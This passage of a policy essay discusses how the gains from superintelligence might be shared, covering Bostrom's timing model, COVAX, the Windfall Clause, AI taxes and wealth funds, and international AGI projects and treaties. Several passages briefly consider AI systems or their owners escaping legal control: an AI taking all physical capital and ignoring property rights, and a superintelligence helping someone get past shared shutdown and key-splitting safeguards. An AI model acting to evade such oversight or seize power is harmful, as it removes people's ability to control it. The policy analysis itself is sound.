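A delay also does harm if people die during it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that does what people want could prevent most of these deaths. He deliberately considers only the interests of people already alive.

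Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if medicine could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x and otherwise provides this medicine, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. But this compares launching now with never launching, and people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer.

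In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe at a constant rate r. A person's annual risk of dying is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. The launch date that gives this person the longest expected life is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year, the formula gives very different answers for different people:

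| Years a person can expect to live without superintelligence | Best time to wait | Risk of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |

No single launch date is best for everyone. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay. He suspects that the opposite view, that someone who has reached about seventy has had a full life and loses little by dying, seems plausible only because old age is now so often miserable.

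Most of his models favour short delays, and the more detailed ones often put the pause after people have the technology but before they fully deploy it, when they could test the real system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

His mortality figures make the joint start in the queue look worse. If each of the thousand people can expect to live another 40 years, about 221 of them will die before the end of year ten. With yearly distribution, about 126 will die before their turn comes, even if nobody takes the places of those who die.

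But Bostrom's paper is about when superintelligence arrives, and he explicitly sets aside most questions about who would benefit. His argument on behalf of the poor depends on those questions. If a poor person got the new medicine ten years after everybody else, the highest acceptable risk in the simple comparison would fall only from 97% to about 96%, because the benefit is so large. If they never got it, the figure would be zero, because they would face the danger of the launch without gaining anything from its success. Anyone who wants to hurry for the sake of the worst off therefore has to show that the benefits will reach them, even if late.

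### People who do not want to be enhanced

All these rules assume that people want to reach the front of the queue. Hughes and Hanson considered people who would refuse to upload or to use technologies that made them faster. Hughes called them "neo-Amish". He supported laws that make employers accommodate disabled workers, but he thought people who one day chose to remain disabled, for instance by refusing repairs to a damaged spine, would have a weaker moral case for accommodation, as would people who refused enhancement. Hanson took a similar view of humans who need more support than an upload does but decline to become one.

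Hughes was uneasy about the implications of this. He did not want to describe everyone who stays organic as an undeserving person who has crippled themselves, and thought the movement needed a better account of how the two kinds of people could live together. Hanson doubted that such an account existed, but said he would be happy to hear one.

People who turn down an enhancement have a weaker claim to be paid as much as those who accept it. But they have just as strong a claim to be safe from enhanced people and to have a say in how they themselves are governed.

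How much someone loses by refusing also depends on how many others accept. In the positional version of the queue, someone who refuses loses something every year for life, rather than only until their turn comes. Rules about timing can't help people who refuse, because they will never take a turn. They would need limits on what the enhanced may do with their advantage. Mehlman has suggested that in some competitive situations the enhanced should act as fiduciaries for the unenhanced, putting the other side's interests first as a trustee must.

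Such rules work only if people can tell who is enhanced. According to Loftis's review of *Wondergenes* (2003), Mehlman proposes a databank with the complete DNA sequence of every American citizen, and routine genetic analysis of everyone. Loftis calls this "chilling", and people who refuse enhancement because they value their privacy would probably agree.

### COVAX and the attempt to vaccinate at an equal pace

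Governments tried something like a joint start during the COVID-19 pandemic. COVAX, a scheme that the World Health Organization (WHO) ran with the vaccine alliance Gavi and the epidemic-preparedness coalition CEPI, bought vaccines for rich and poor countries together. It planned to send doses in proportion to population until every participating country had enough for 20% of its people, and to consider how badly each country needed more only after that.

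Under COVAX's rule, each country was to advance at the same rate, with health workers and the most vulnerable people first. COVAX did not store doses until everyone could start, so it avoided most of the waste of the joint start in the queue. The rule was simple enough for nearly two hundred governments to understand, and no country had to prove that its need was greater than another's.

Ezekiel Emanuel and eighteen colleagues, including Allen Buchanan, criticised it in *Science* in September 2020. They argued that equal shares ignore differences in need, since a country where few people are dying gets as many doses per head as one where the disease is out of control. Under their Fair Priority Model, vaccines would go first to the places where each dose would prevent the most premature death, measured in years of life lost. The next priority would be reducing poverty and other serious social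 and economic harm, and the last would be ending community transmission. Governments could favour their own residents until they had enough vaccine to keep the epidemic from growing at home, and should then release the rest to countries in greater need.

Neither rule determined how COVID-19 vaccines were distributed. According to Our World in Data, roughly three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose by the end of 2021, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX had hoped to supply about two billion doses that year but delivered fewer than one billion.

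The main reason is that the rule applied only to doses COVAX had, and rich governments could also buy their own. They had ordered hundreds of millions directly from manufacturers in 2020, before COVAX had raised much money, so they were ahead of it in the queue. A government could belong to COVAX, publicly support equal access and still vaccinate most of its population first, and its voters would have been furious if it had stopped at 20%.

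COVAX also depended heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the country kept the doses for its own people and did not resume exports to COVAX until November. Donations from rich countries filled part of the gap, but many arrived late or close to their expiry date.

Compulsory licences would probably not have closed the gap quickly. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but no other company was selling a copy of its vaccine by the end of 2021. Manufacturers needed equipment, ingredients and practical knowledge as well as permission to use the patents.

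In October 2021 COVAX departed from its formula and reserved that month's supply for the countries with the fewest doses from any source. Equal shares no longer made sense when some countries were already giving third doses and others had barely begun giving first doses.

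## Sharing the income from advanced AI

Den Otter would have accepted a guaranteed equal share of the Solar System, but he did not think AI came with such a guarantee. Several later proposals are meant to provide one. They would let a few companies develop advanced AI but require them to give everyone else part of the income.

One argument for sharing the profits from generative AI is that doing so would partly pay people for the material it learned from, which they took centuries to produce (*Democratising AI*, 2023). People who lose their jobs to AI have a more direct claim to a share.

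### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if AI ever makes them enormous. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* as a voluntary contract that companies would sign long before they knew whether they would have to pay. The amount owed depends on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues defined a windfall as profits of about 1% of that output, and found no company in history that had earned so much.

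The illustrative scale works like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above 10%. Suppose world output is $100 trillion, a little less than it is now, and a company makes $5 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $800 billion on the remaining $4 trillion. The total is $809 billion, or about 16% of its profit. The last column of the table shows the payment divided equally among eight billion people.

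| Profit as share of world output | Payment | Share of profit | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| 1% | $9 billion | 0.9% | $1 |
| 2% | $209 billion | 10% | $26 |
| 5% | $809 billion | 16% | $101 |
| 20% | $6.8 trillion | 34% | $851 |

These sums could help the very poor a great deal, but even payments from a company that earned a fifth of world output would not replace anyone's wages in a rich country.

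The promise would bind the signatory and its subsidiaries, so the signatory could not avoid paying by moving profits between them. Selling the AI would not avoid payment either, because the sale price would count as profit. A rival that had never signed would owe nothing. The signatory would pay a separate body, called the distributor, which would be the other party to the contract.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would get the money after that. They favour spending it worldwide and want everybody to have some say, but do not choose between equal payments, payments to states and spending on whatever does the most good. They doubt that cash for everyone should be the whole plan, since preventing malaria, for example, seems to do more good per dollar. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of technology, has been designing a "Windfall Trust" in which everyone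 born on Earth would have a share. According to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the trust would pay the poorest first, gradually raising the lowest incomes.

A company might sign to please its staff and customers, or to make a government less likely to seize its assets. Signing would also be cheap if a windfall seemed unlikely or far off. O'Keefe and his co-authors imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost of about $650 million, nearly 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015.

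But the cost rises steeply as the prospect of paying gets closer. By the same method, a company with a 20% chance of owing that much in five years would put the cost of the promise at about $576 billion, almost nine hundred times as much. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore thought companies needed to sign early. They named no signatory in 2020, and no AI company appears to have signed since.

OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to a hundred times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it replaced the limit with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company. The foundation may be better off if OpenAI is merely very successful, since it no longer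 has to wait for investors to reach their limit. But if profits became extremely large, the old rule would have given it nearly all of the excess, and it now gets about a quarter. So a company can revise a promise about extreme profits by ordinary legal means, years before it has a decisive advantage. The foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists windfall mechanisms among the ideas that deserve study.

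### Taxes and shares as machines replace workers

Governments could instead tax AI, or give people shares in it. Which of these works depends on who earns the income in an automated economy. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the options with a simple model of production:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI)).

Producing goods and services requires physical capital, including computer chips and robots, and the thinking that directs it, which people and AI software supply. Capital and thinking are each useless without the other. Whichever grows more slowly limits how much the other can produce, and its owners collect a growing share of the income.

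Growiec and colleagues consider three main scenarios. In the first, AI remains a tool that people use. In the second, AI performs some essential tasks alone while others still need people. In both cases, AI software eventually becomes so plentiful, compared with the people it depends on, that its share of income falls towards zero. Workers and owners of capital divide the rest. Inequality rises at first and then gradually falls back towards its earlier level, though the fall may take longer in the second scenario.

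Under full automation, by contrast, AI can do every essential task, so output no longer depends on human work. Companies can also copy software onto any spare chip, so only physical capital is still scarce. The owners of that capital therefore receive a share of income that approaches 100%.

Many people would respond with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Growiec and his co-authors say that this alone has no effect on inequality as they measure it. That is true of absolute gaps. If one person earns $10,000 and another $90,000, giving each $10,000 leaves them $80,000 apart, but the richer person then has five times as much as the poorer one, down from nine. Who pays for the basic income is a more important question.

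Suppose machines do all the work in a country of ten people, and one of them owns all the machines. A 40% tax on the owner's income, divided equally among all ten, gives each person 4% of total income and leaves the owner with 64%. The gap between the owner and everyone else falls from 100 percentage points to 60. The government could get the same result by dividing 40% of the shares equally among all ten people, a policy called universal basic capital. In the model's long run, income gaps under a tax at rate τ are likewise proportional to 1 − τ.

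Under the tax, the owner still has all the machines and has a reason every year to hide income, move abroad or lobby for a lower rate. Under universal basic capital, the other nine own a share of the machines, so their income grows automatically as the machines multiply. But they must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would gradually become concentrated again.

The table summarises the results for five policies. It assumes that the government pays out any revenue equally.

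| Policy | Ownership of capital | Income inequality at first | Long run under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Spreads | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Stays concentrated | Lower | Lower |
| Permits to build chips and robots | Stays concentrated | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on consumption | Stays concentrated | Somewhat lower | Somewhat lower |
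| Tax on the use of AI software | Stays concentrated | Lower, perhaps by the most | Unchanged |

The tax on AI in the last row is often called a token tax, after the units of text that language models process. It could work very well at first because so few people own the leading AI companies. But if software ends up earning almost nothing compared with chips and robots, the tax will raise little.

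That prediction assumes each input earns roughly what it contributes to output. Growiec and his co-authors deliberately leave out monopoly power. If only one company had the best AI, it could charge far more than if the software were plentiful, so a token tax might keep working for as long as the company kept its lead. Their results also give only the direction of each effect, so a government could not use them to decide how high to set a tax.

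Any of these taxes can drive capital abroad unless countries cooperate. One suggestion is to base a company's contribution on its sales in a country, wherever its data centres are. Countries that own little of the AI they use are in a worse position because the profits go to foreigners. Their citizens may become more equal only by becoming poorer.

### What companies and politicians have proposed

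OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a "public wealth fund", among other ideas that the company called "early and exploratory". According to Futurism, the fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Futurism objected that this would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government between 1% and 5% of its shares to start the fund, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes more than a year of talks. In June, *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026) reported that senior officials had begun to explore taking stakes in the leading companies.

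Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year by distributing 5% of its value. If the companies gave 5% of their shares instead of 50%, the payment would be about $100.

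Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes stronger measures as unemployment rises. Even if unemployment stays near 5%, Anthropic would let certain existing savings accounts hold shares in AI companies. At around 10%, it would mainly expand unemployment insurance. It reserves basic income, wealth funds and other ways of sharing equity for unprecedented unemployment, and says it is less certain what to do then. In an essay with the same title, Amodei suggests funding a basic income by taxing relevant companies or raising capital gains tax.

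It makes sense to wait for evidence before spending so much money. But by the time unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the companies that were supposed to give up equity would probably be much richer and have more influence over whether they did.

Public ownership might also make the government less willing to regulate AI. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that slowed AI development would reduce the value of its own fund, and voters who received a yearly payment might object. Any plan that combines a wealth fund with a legal limit on the pace of development would have to deal with this conflict. The funds were still proposals in the autumn, when Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argued against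 an AI wealth fund.

### Whether the winner would pay

All these plans require somebody to hand over money or property after becoming extremely powerful. O'Keefe et al. raise this problem themselves. A company that owed money under the Clause would by definition be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and it might find a loophole, win every lawsuit, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers.

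Suppose the company that makes $5 trillion and owes $809 billion cares only about money, and would lose the whole $5 trillion if it refused to pay and a court enforced the contract. It should pay only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is at least 16%. An ordinary company in a country with working courts would usually put the chance much higher, but one with a decisive advantage might put it close to zero.

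Taxes face the same difficulty. In January 2026 Amodei warned billionaires that if they did not support a good tax on AI wealth, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob" (Fortune, 2026). This is a strong argument as long as the public can still impose a tax, but an owner whose machines do all the work, and perhaps guard the property, has less to fear from strikes or riots.

One reply is to make the promise legally binding. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that American courts would generally enforce the Clause because they favour promises to charity, especially when the recipient has relied on them. Shareholders might sue the directors for giving away their money, but the answer is that courts should judge the decision by its expected cost when the company signed. The contract could make enforcement easier by naming courts with a wide reach and requiring the company to pay the distributor's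 legal fees and share with the distributor any AI that would help the company in court.

These measures would restrain a company that still needs banks, staff and a government's protection, and they would help an honest winner keep its word even if its shareholders objected. They would do little to restrain a winner that can ignore courts, because it could refuse to hand over the AI as easily as the money.

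Paying early avoids some of this. Under the Clause's 1% bracket, a company would start paying before it had a windfall. These early payments would get the distributor running and make it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound. But the amounts are small. In the earlier example, the company would have paid only $9 billion in the year its profits reached $1 trillion.

A government could collect more by selling permits. The redistribution paper discusses a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which companies must buy a permit before they build robots or computing capacity, and citizens receive the revenue. This is harder to evade than a tax on later profits because companies must pay before they are allowed to build. But people who spend an early payment will have none of it left when the AI economy starts growing rapidly, and will then depend on the next payment.

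Spreading ownership in advance solves that problem, because shares rise in value along with the companies. It also makes it harder for a company to break its word, since it would have to openly confiscate property from millions of registered owners rather than simply fail to make a donation. Managers could still try to cheat shareholders less openly, by never paying a dividend or by moving the best AI into another company. Sanders's bill would have an independent commission vote the public's shares, which might prevent this. The Windfall Clause could also pay in shares, but O'Keefe and his co-authors would make them non-voting to avoid legal complications.

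Early ownership is the best of these replies, but it is the hardest for companies to accept because they give something up even if no windfall ever comes. It also depends on somebody enforcing property rights. Growiec and his co-authors consider a scenario in which AI takes all physical capital and ignores human property rights, at which point "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant". A company or country strong enough to ignore the law could do the same, and owning shares would be no defence. Early ownership is more useful before anyone becomes that powerful, when the owners and their governments can still use their votes and wealth to prevent it.

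### Money, rank and the people outside

Even a yearly payment cannot buy everything that early users of a technology might gain. Suppose a laboratory auctions the first hundred places in an uploading project. If everyone in the world gets $1,000, the same hundred people can still outbid the rest, and the price may rise. Equal payments do not help people get positional goods like these because they leave everyone's rank in wealth unchanged.

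Income-sharing schemes also don't give people power. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that the Windfall Clause leaves control of advanced AI in private hands, and say they have mostly discussed who should benefit from the technology. A person whose whole income came from a company that could stop paying at any time would be like Pettit's worker, who speaks freely only because the employer allows it. Legally secure shares would make that person less dependent, but a small holding would give them little influence over what the company built.

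Still, sharing income reaches people whom den Otter's team would have left out. Small children, people who have never heard of the project and people who refuse enhancement can all receive a dividend, and nobody has to delay a useful technology until they are ready. Income sharing can also partly succeed. A fund that collects only half of what companies owe can still pay half the dividend, but if a team's members ascend at slightly different times, only one may survive.

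How many outsiders benefit depends on whether the fund pays people in one country or worldwide. Sanders's fund would pay everyone in America, and the same money divided among eight billion people would come to about $44 each. O'Keefe and his co-authors consider worldwide reach a main advantage of the Clause over most taxes, though they are unsure which is better overall and do not intend it to replace taxation. They expected governments to spend tax revenue mainly on their own citizens, and the countries where the winning companies are based will probably be rich already.

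## Sharing access to the technology and control over it

Someone who lives on an AI dividend may still be unable to use the best AI or influence what its owners do with it. Some proposals would therefore share the technology itself, either by guaranteeing people access to it or by giving more people and countries some control over it.

### Guaranteed access and compute allotments

In May 2024 Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute" as an alternative to a universal basic income. As Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024) reported, everybody would get a slice of the computing power behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, to use or resell. TechSpot noted that he gave no further details. In February 2025 he was open to a "compute budget" that would "enable everyone on Earth to use a lot of AI", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman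 admits that AI's benefits may not be widely distributed* (2025). The commentator Weeks quotes a later remark in which he preferred "collective ownership" of compute, shares or something else.

Suppose a company has ten million chips and divides half of their time equally among the world's eight billion people. Each person gets 54 seconds of one chip's time a day. That may be enough for a good deal of ordinary use, but the company still has as much computing power as everyone else put together. Many poor people would probably sell their slice, and the scheme would then amount to a dividend. Its advantage over giving people shares they can sell is that someone who sells this year's slice still gets next year's.

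People also need skills and electricity to use computing power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found it unclear whether AI infrastructure given to poorer countries would develop local talent or sit unused for lack of experts. A shortage of experts is mainly a problem for countries that want to build AI, since people can use a chatbot in ordinary language. That helps explain why ChatGPT spread so quickly in poorer countries.

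Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, ask whether sharing schemes might be redundant, since companies already offered the main chatbots in most countries. The market may spread ordinary AI without them, but it is less likely to provide the most expensive systems to people who can't pay, or chips to countries that face export controls. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that if the present course continues, billions of people could miss out on AI's benefits.

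Governments may also share access for selfish reasons. A country with leading AI companies could offer others access or computing power if they adopt its safety standards or help enforce its export controls. Such a deal may benefit both sides, but the stronger country could use it to force the weaker one into policies against the weaker country's interests. Dennis and colleagues point out that people who want poorer countries to be self-reliant see this leverage as a defect, while a government that wants influence may see it as an advantage. They suggest starting with low-risk projects, such as basic digital infrastructure, while countries negotiate the rest.

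The value of guaranteed access depends on who can withdraw it. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes a trade-off between publishing a model's weights and hosting the model. If a company publishes the weights, nobody can take the model away again, even if it turns out to be dangerous. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can tighten the controls when a problem appears, but it can also cut people off because of censorship or sanctions. Users of a hosted model therefore depend on the company's permission, like Pettit's worker.

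### Unequal agents and unequal advice

Even if everyone has access, some people may have far more of it. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a person can use an AI agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many agents the person can run. These agents carry out long tasks with little supervision.

They argue that agents could divide people in ways that earlier technologies did not. A person who can run a thousand agents has something closer to a workforce than a tool. Agents also compete directly, for example when a customer's agent bargains with a company's, so the side with the better agent may win.

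More agents do not always help. Very similar agents produce overlapping work, so adding more of them soon achieves little. A few agents with different models, tools or roles can do better than a larger uniform group, and several weak agents can sometimes beat a strong one. This is mildly encouraging for people with a small allotment, though the rich can also buy a variety of agents.

Sharp and colleagues consider "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to an agent good enough to be really useful. They compare such an agent to what Rawls called primary goods, which people need whatever they want from life. Some people could still have better agents than others, or more of them. That inequality seems fair when an agent helps someone fill in a form or understand a diagnosis, because the help is worth the same whatever other people have. In a negotiation, however,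 an agent is partly a positional good, meaning that its value depends on how it compares with the other side's. A customer given a better agent for free would get a better deal from a company only until the company upgraded its own agent.

The paper leaves open what a fair distribution would be, and is cautious about remedies. A cap on agents could hold back innovation, and forced redistribution of computing power could take it from large projects that benefit everyone. If a government guaranteed access through a single supplier, people might become locked in to that supplier. Governments might also let companies export only weakened agents, which would leave foreign buyers with a worse product however much they paid. Some of this is speculation, since most evidence on AI and jobs predates agents that could work alone.

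*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what happens if political leaders need AI advice to keep up with events. It imagines history at ten times its normal speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. If AI sped up events this much, a government with superintelligent advisers would have a great advantage over one without them, though even good advice would not make humans think or parliaments meet much faster.

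MacAskill and Moorhouse want access to frontier AI to remain open to many parties within and across countries. They would also spread data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries. They aim to prevent an extreme concentration of power that would be hard to reverse. Several independent parties need good advice for this, though not everyone needs equally good advice. They think people may have to settle who gets superintelligent help before it exists. Otherwise, whoever gets the help first could use it to decide who else may have it.

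### Capabilities that are dangerous to share

A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. Developers may therefore release a dangerous capability only to selected users, or hold it back for a time. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would mass-produce fake text with it. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

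*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that the systems best able to protect people from dangerous AI would probably also be exceptionally easy to misuse, which would be a problem for any organisation meant to spread advanced AI.

Giving defenders a head start makes sense, but it matters who gets one. Suppose a bank needs six months to repair its software, and a model that anybody can download matches the restricted one after four months, roughly the recent gap between open and closed models. A bank with early access is exposed for two months, while one that has to wait for the open model is exposed for six. A developer is likely to know the banks in its own country best, so it could leave foreign banks exposed for three times as long, even without any ill will.

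The conflict is much smaller if people can share the protection a model provides without sharing the model itself. Whoever has the model could use it to search widely used software for flaws and send the repairs to everyone. Ho and colleagues suggested that an international body might use its own AI to fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This would work less well in biology, where designing a new medicine may require the same capability that could help design a weapon. Some researchers would then have to go without that capability, probably starting with those in countries the developer distrusted.

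### A joint project to build AI

Plans to share control go further, because they would let more countries decide what somebody builds in the first place.

In 2023, Ho and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind, the Frontier AI Collaborative. Governments and companies would jointly buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to people the market served badly. One model for it was Gavi, the vaccine alliance that had helped run COVAX. To join, countries might have to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. Poor members would get affordable access, systems that worked in their languages, and help with education and infrastructure. Ho and colleagues did not settle who would make the decisions.

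Ho and colleagues doubted whether the Collaborative would be a good way to help poor countries, whose difficulties were much more fundamental than a lack of AI. It also had the weakness that undid COVAX. It would control only the AI it managed to buy or build, so the leading companies and their governments could stay ahead of it.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains why some people want one project to have a monopoly. Whoever built superintelligence first might gain a decisive advantage, and nobody could then make them give power back.

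*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) draws on the example of Intelsat, the organisation countries founded in 1964 to own a global satellite communications network. Others had compared an international AI project to the Manhattan Project or CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Hadshar and MacAskill think Intelsat is a closer match because people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than war or science.

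Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note its author describes as work in progress, sets out a detailed design for such a project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and then superintelligence, and its members would stop training frontier models outside it. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join, as could large companies, though the companies would get no votes.

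The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. The remaining 23% would be for sale. Since votes are allocated by shares, the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

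The second condition is missing from the draft treaty at the end of the note, which could matter a lot. If companies bought the whole 23% and the votes attached to those shares lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make even the major decisions alone.

The other founders would have physical safeguards as well. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down all of it. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the AI's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. These safeguards are more reassuring than a voting rule, which a government could ignore, but they have to be working before a superintelligence can help someone get around them.

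A poor country that didn't join could still buy restricted access cheaply and trade in AI products, if it were in good standing. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get part of the 10% of shares that the project would divide half equally between countries and half by population. If 190 countries took part, even India would receive only about 0.9% of the shares. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, so this allocation would not give any country a seat.

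The formula would also treat individuals very unequally. If the project earned $5 trillion in a year and paid it all out, India would get about $31 per person, while Tuvalu, with some 10,000 people, would get about $130,000.

Forethought admits that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends the plan as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. The arrangement would be temporary, since members would have to agree on a permanent one by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came sooner. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. But by then other countries could bargain with their growing ability to build satellites, and they might have nothing comparable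 five years after AGI.

The influence of countries that make essential chips and chipmaking machines is therefore greatest at the beginning. According to Forethought, they could threaten to stop supplying the United States, or to supply China instead. The United States would also benefit from a deal by sharing the costs and attracting foreign researchers. Forethought expects a deal to become more likely if governments come to believe an intelligence explosion is close, but they would then have little time to negotiate.

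### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a much less ambitious model. Private companies would keep developing AGI under rules set by their governments, with stricter corporate governance, and people worldwide could buy shares in them. The plan also includes measures to reduce the risk that a government seizes those shares. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", or more precisely something the status quo imperfectly resembles. He offers the model for comparison with others and does not hold it with great conviction.

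Its main attraction is that it can start without a new organisation or treaty. Investors in many countries would also have a common interest in protecting their property, which might discourage a government from taking everything for itself.

Anyone with money could buy shares, but latecomers would pay more. If a company becomes a hundred times as valuable, a share that cost $100 at the start would later cost $10,000. Someone with no savings would get nothing unless a government or charity bought shares for them. The directors and largest owners would make the decisions, within limits set by the company's home government, and most foreign shareholders cannot vote for that government. The model therefore shares wealth more widely than power, and it relies on the home government to restrain a company that tries to use its AI to take over.

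### A treaty to stop everyone

Countries could agree that nobody will build superintelligence for now, instead of deciding who may take part in building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000.

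The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Several well-known models of 2025 needed somewhat more than that. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone with computing power equal to more than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At full speed, sixteen of these chips take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so cheating on unmonitored hardware would be very slow.

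These limits would not work for long by themselves. Each year, better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two thirds. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations could achieve what takes 10^24 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research into better methods too, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

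Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that inspections could work. Verification has succeeded in the past when a weapon was easy to distinguish from civilian technology and was not part of the ordinary economy, and the paper expects a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. That expectation is doubtful if companies train their most powerful models on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. Scher and colleagues rely instead on locating the chips and monitoring their use. They accept that no country yet has the political will for such a treaty and suggest building up to it in stages.

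The treaty would go further than den Otter in denying people a head start, because its limits would apply to the United States and China as much as to everyone else. But those two countries would have far more control over the treaty. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto, and could add other countries to the council if both agreed. The treaty's other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but would have no vote on changes.

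Poorer members of the treaty could use existing AI, and might receive security guarantees and access to computing power for permitted purposes. But the treaty would preserve part of today's leaders' advantage. By mid-2025, companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. They could keep using these models, while a country that had none could not train one unless the rules changed. Anyone can download many of the older models, but the owners of the others would decide who could use them.

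This leads to the objection that the treaty could permanently deny most of humanity access to superintelligence. It would have no end date, so either government could keep everyone from superintelligence for ever, including people who might have lived much longer with its help. Or the two governments could agree to amend the treaty and build superintelligence together, while all other countries remained under inspection. A country that expected this could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, so leaving would not free it from the ban.

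Scher and colleagues answer a related worry about authoritarian government. They argue that without a treaty, one to ten people may end up controlling the first superintelligence, and that a halt would allow time to set up better institutions. They would lift the halt once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years and a global project was proceeding under international monitoring. World leaders might also require progress against the concentration of power.

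This is a good reply to anyone who thinks most countries would have more say if the race continued. But the draft article on how long the treaty lasts includes none of these conditions. It could require that training limits rise only for a project that all members share, and only if a large majority of them agree. The United States and China might refuse to sign such a treaty, but other countries could at least ask for these terms before giving up their chips.

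### The precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries have preserved a head start by treaty before, in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the NPT's.

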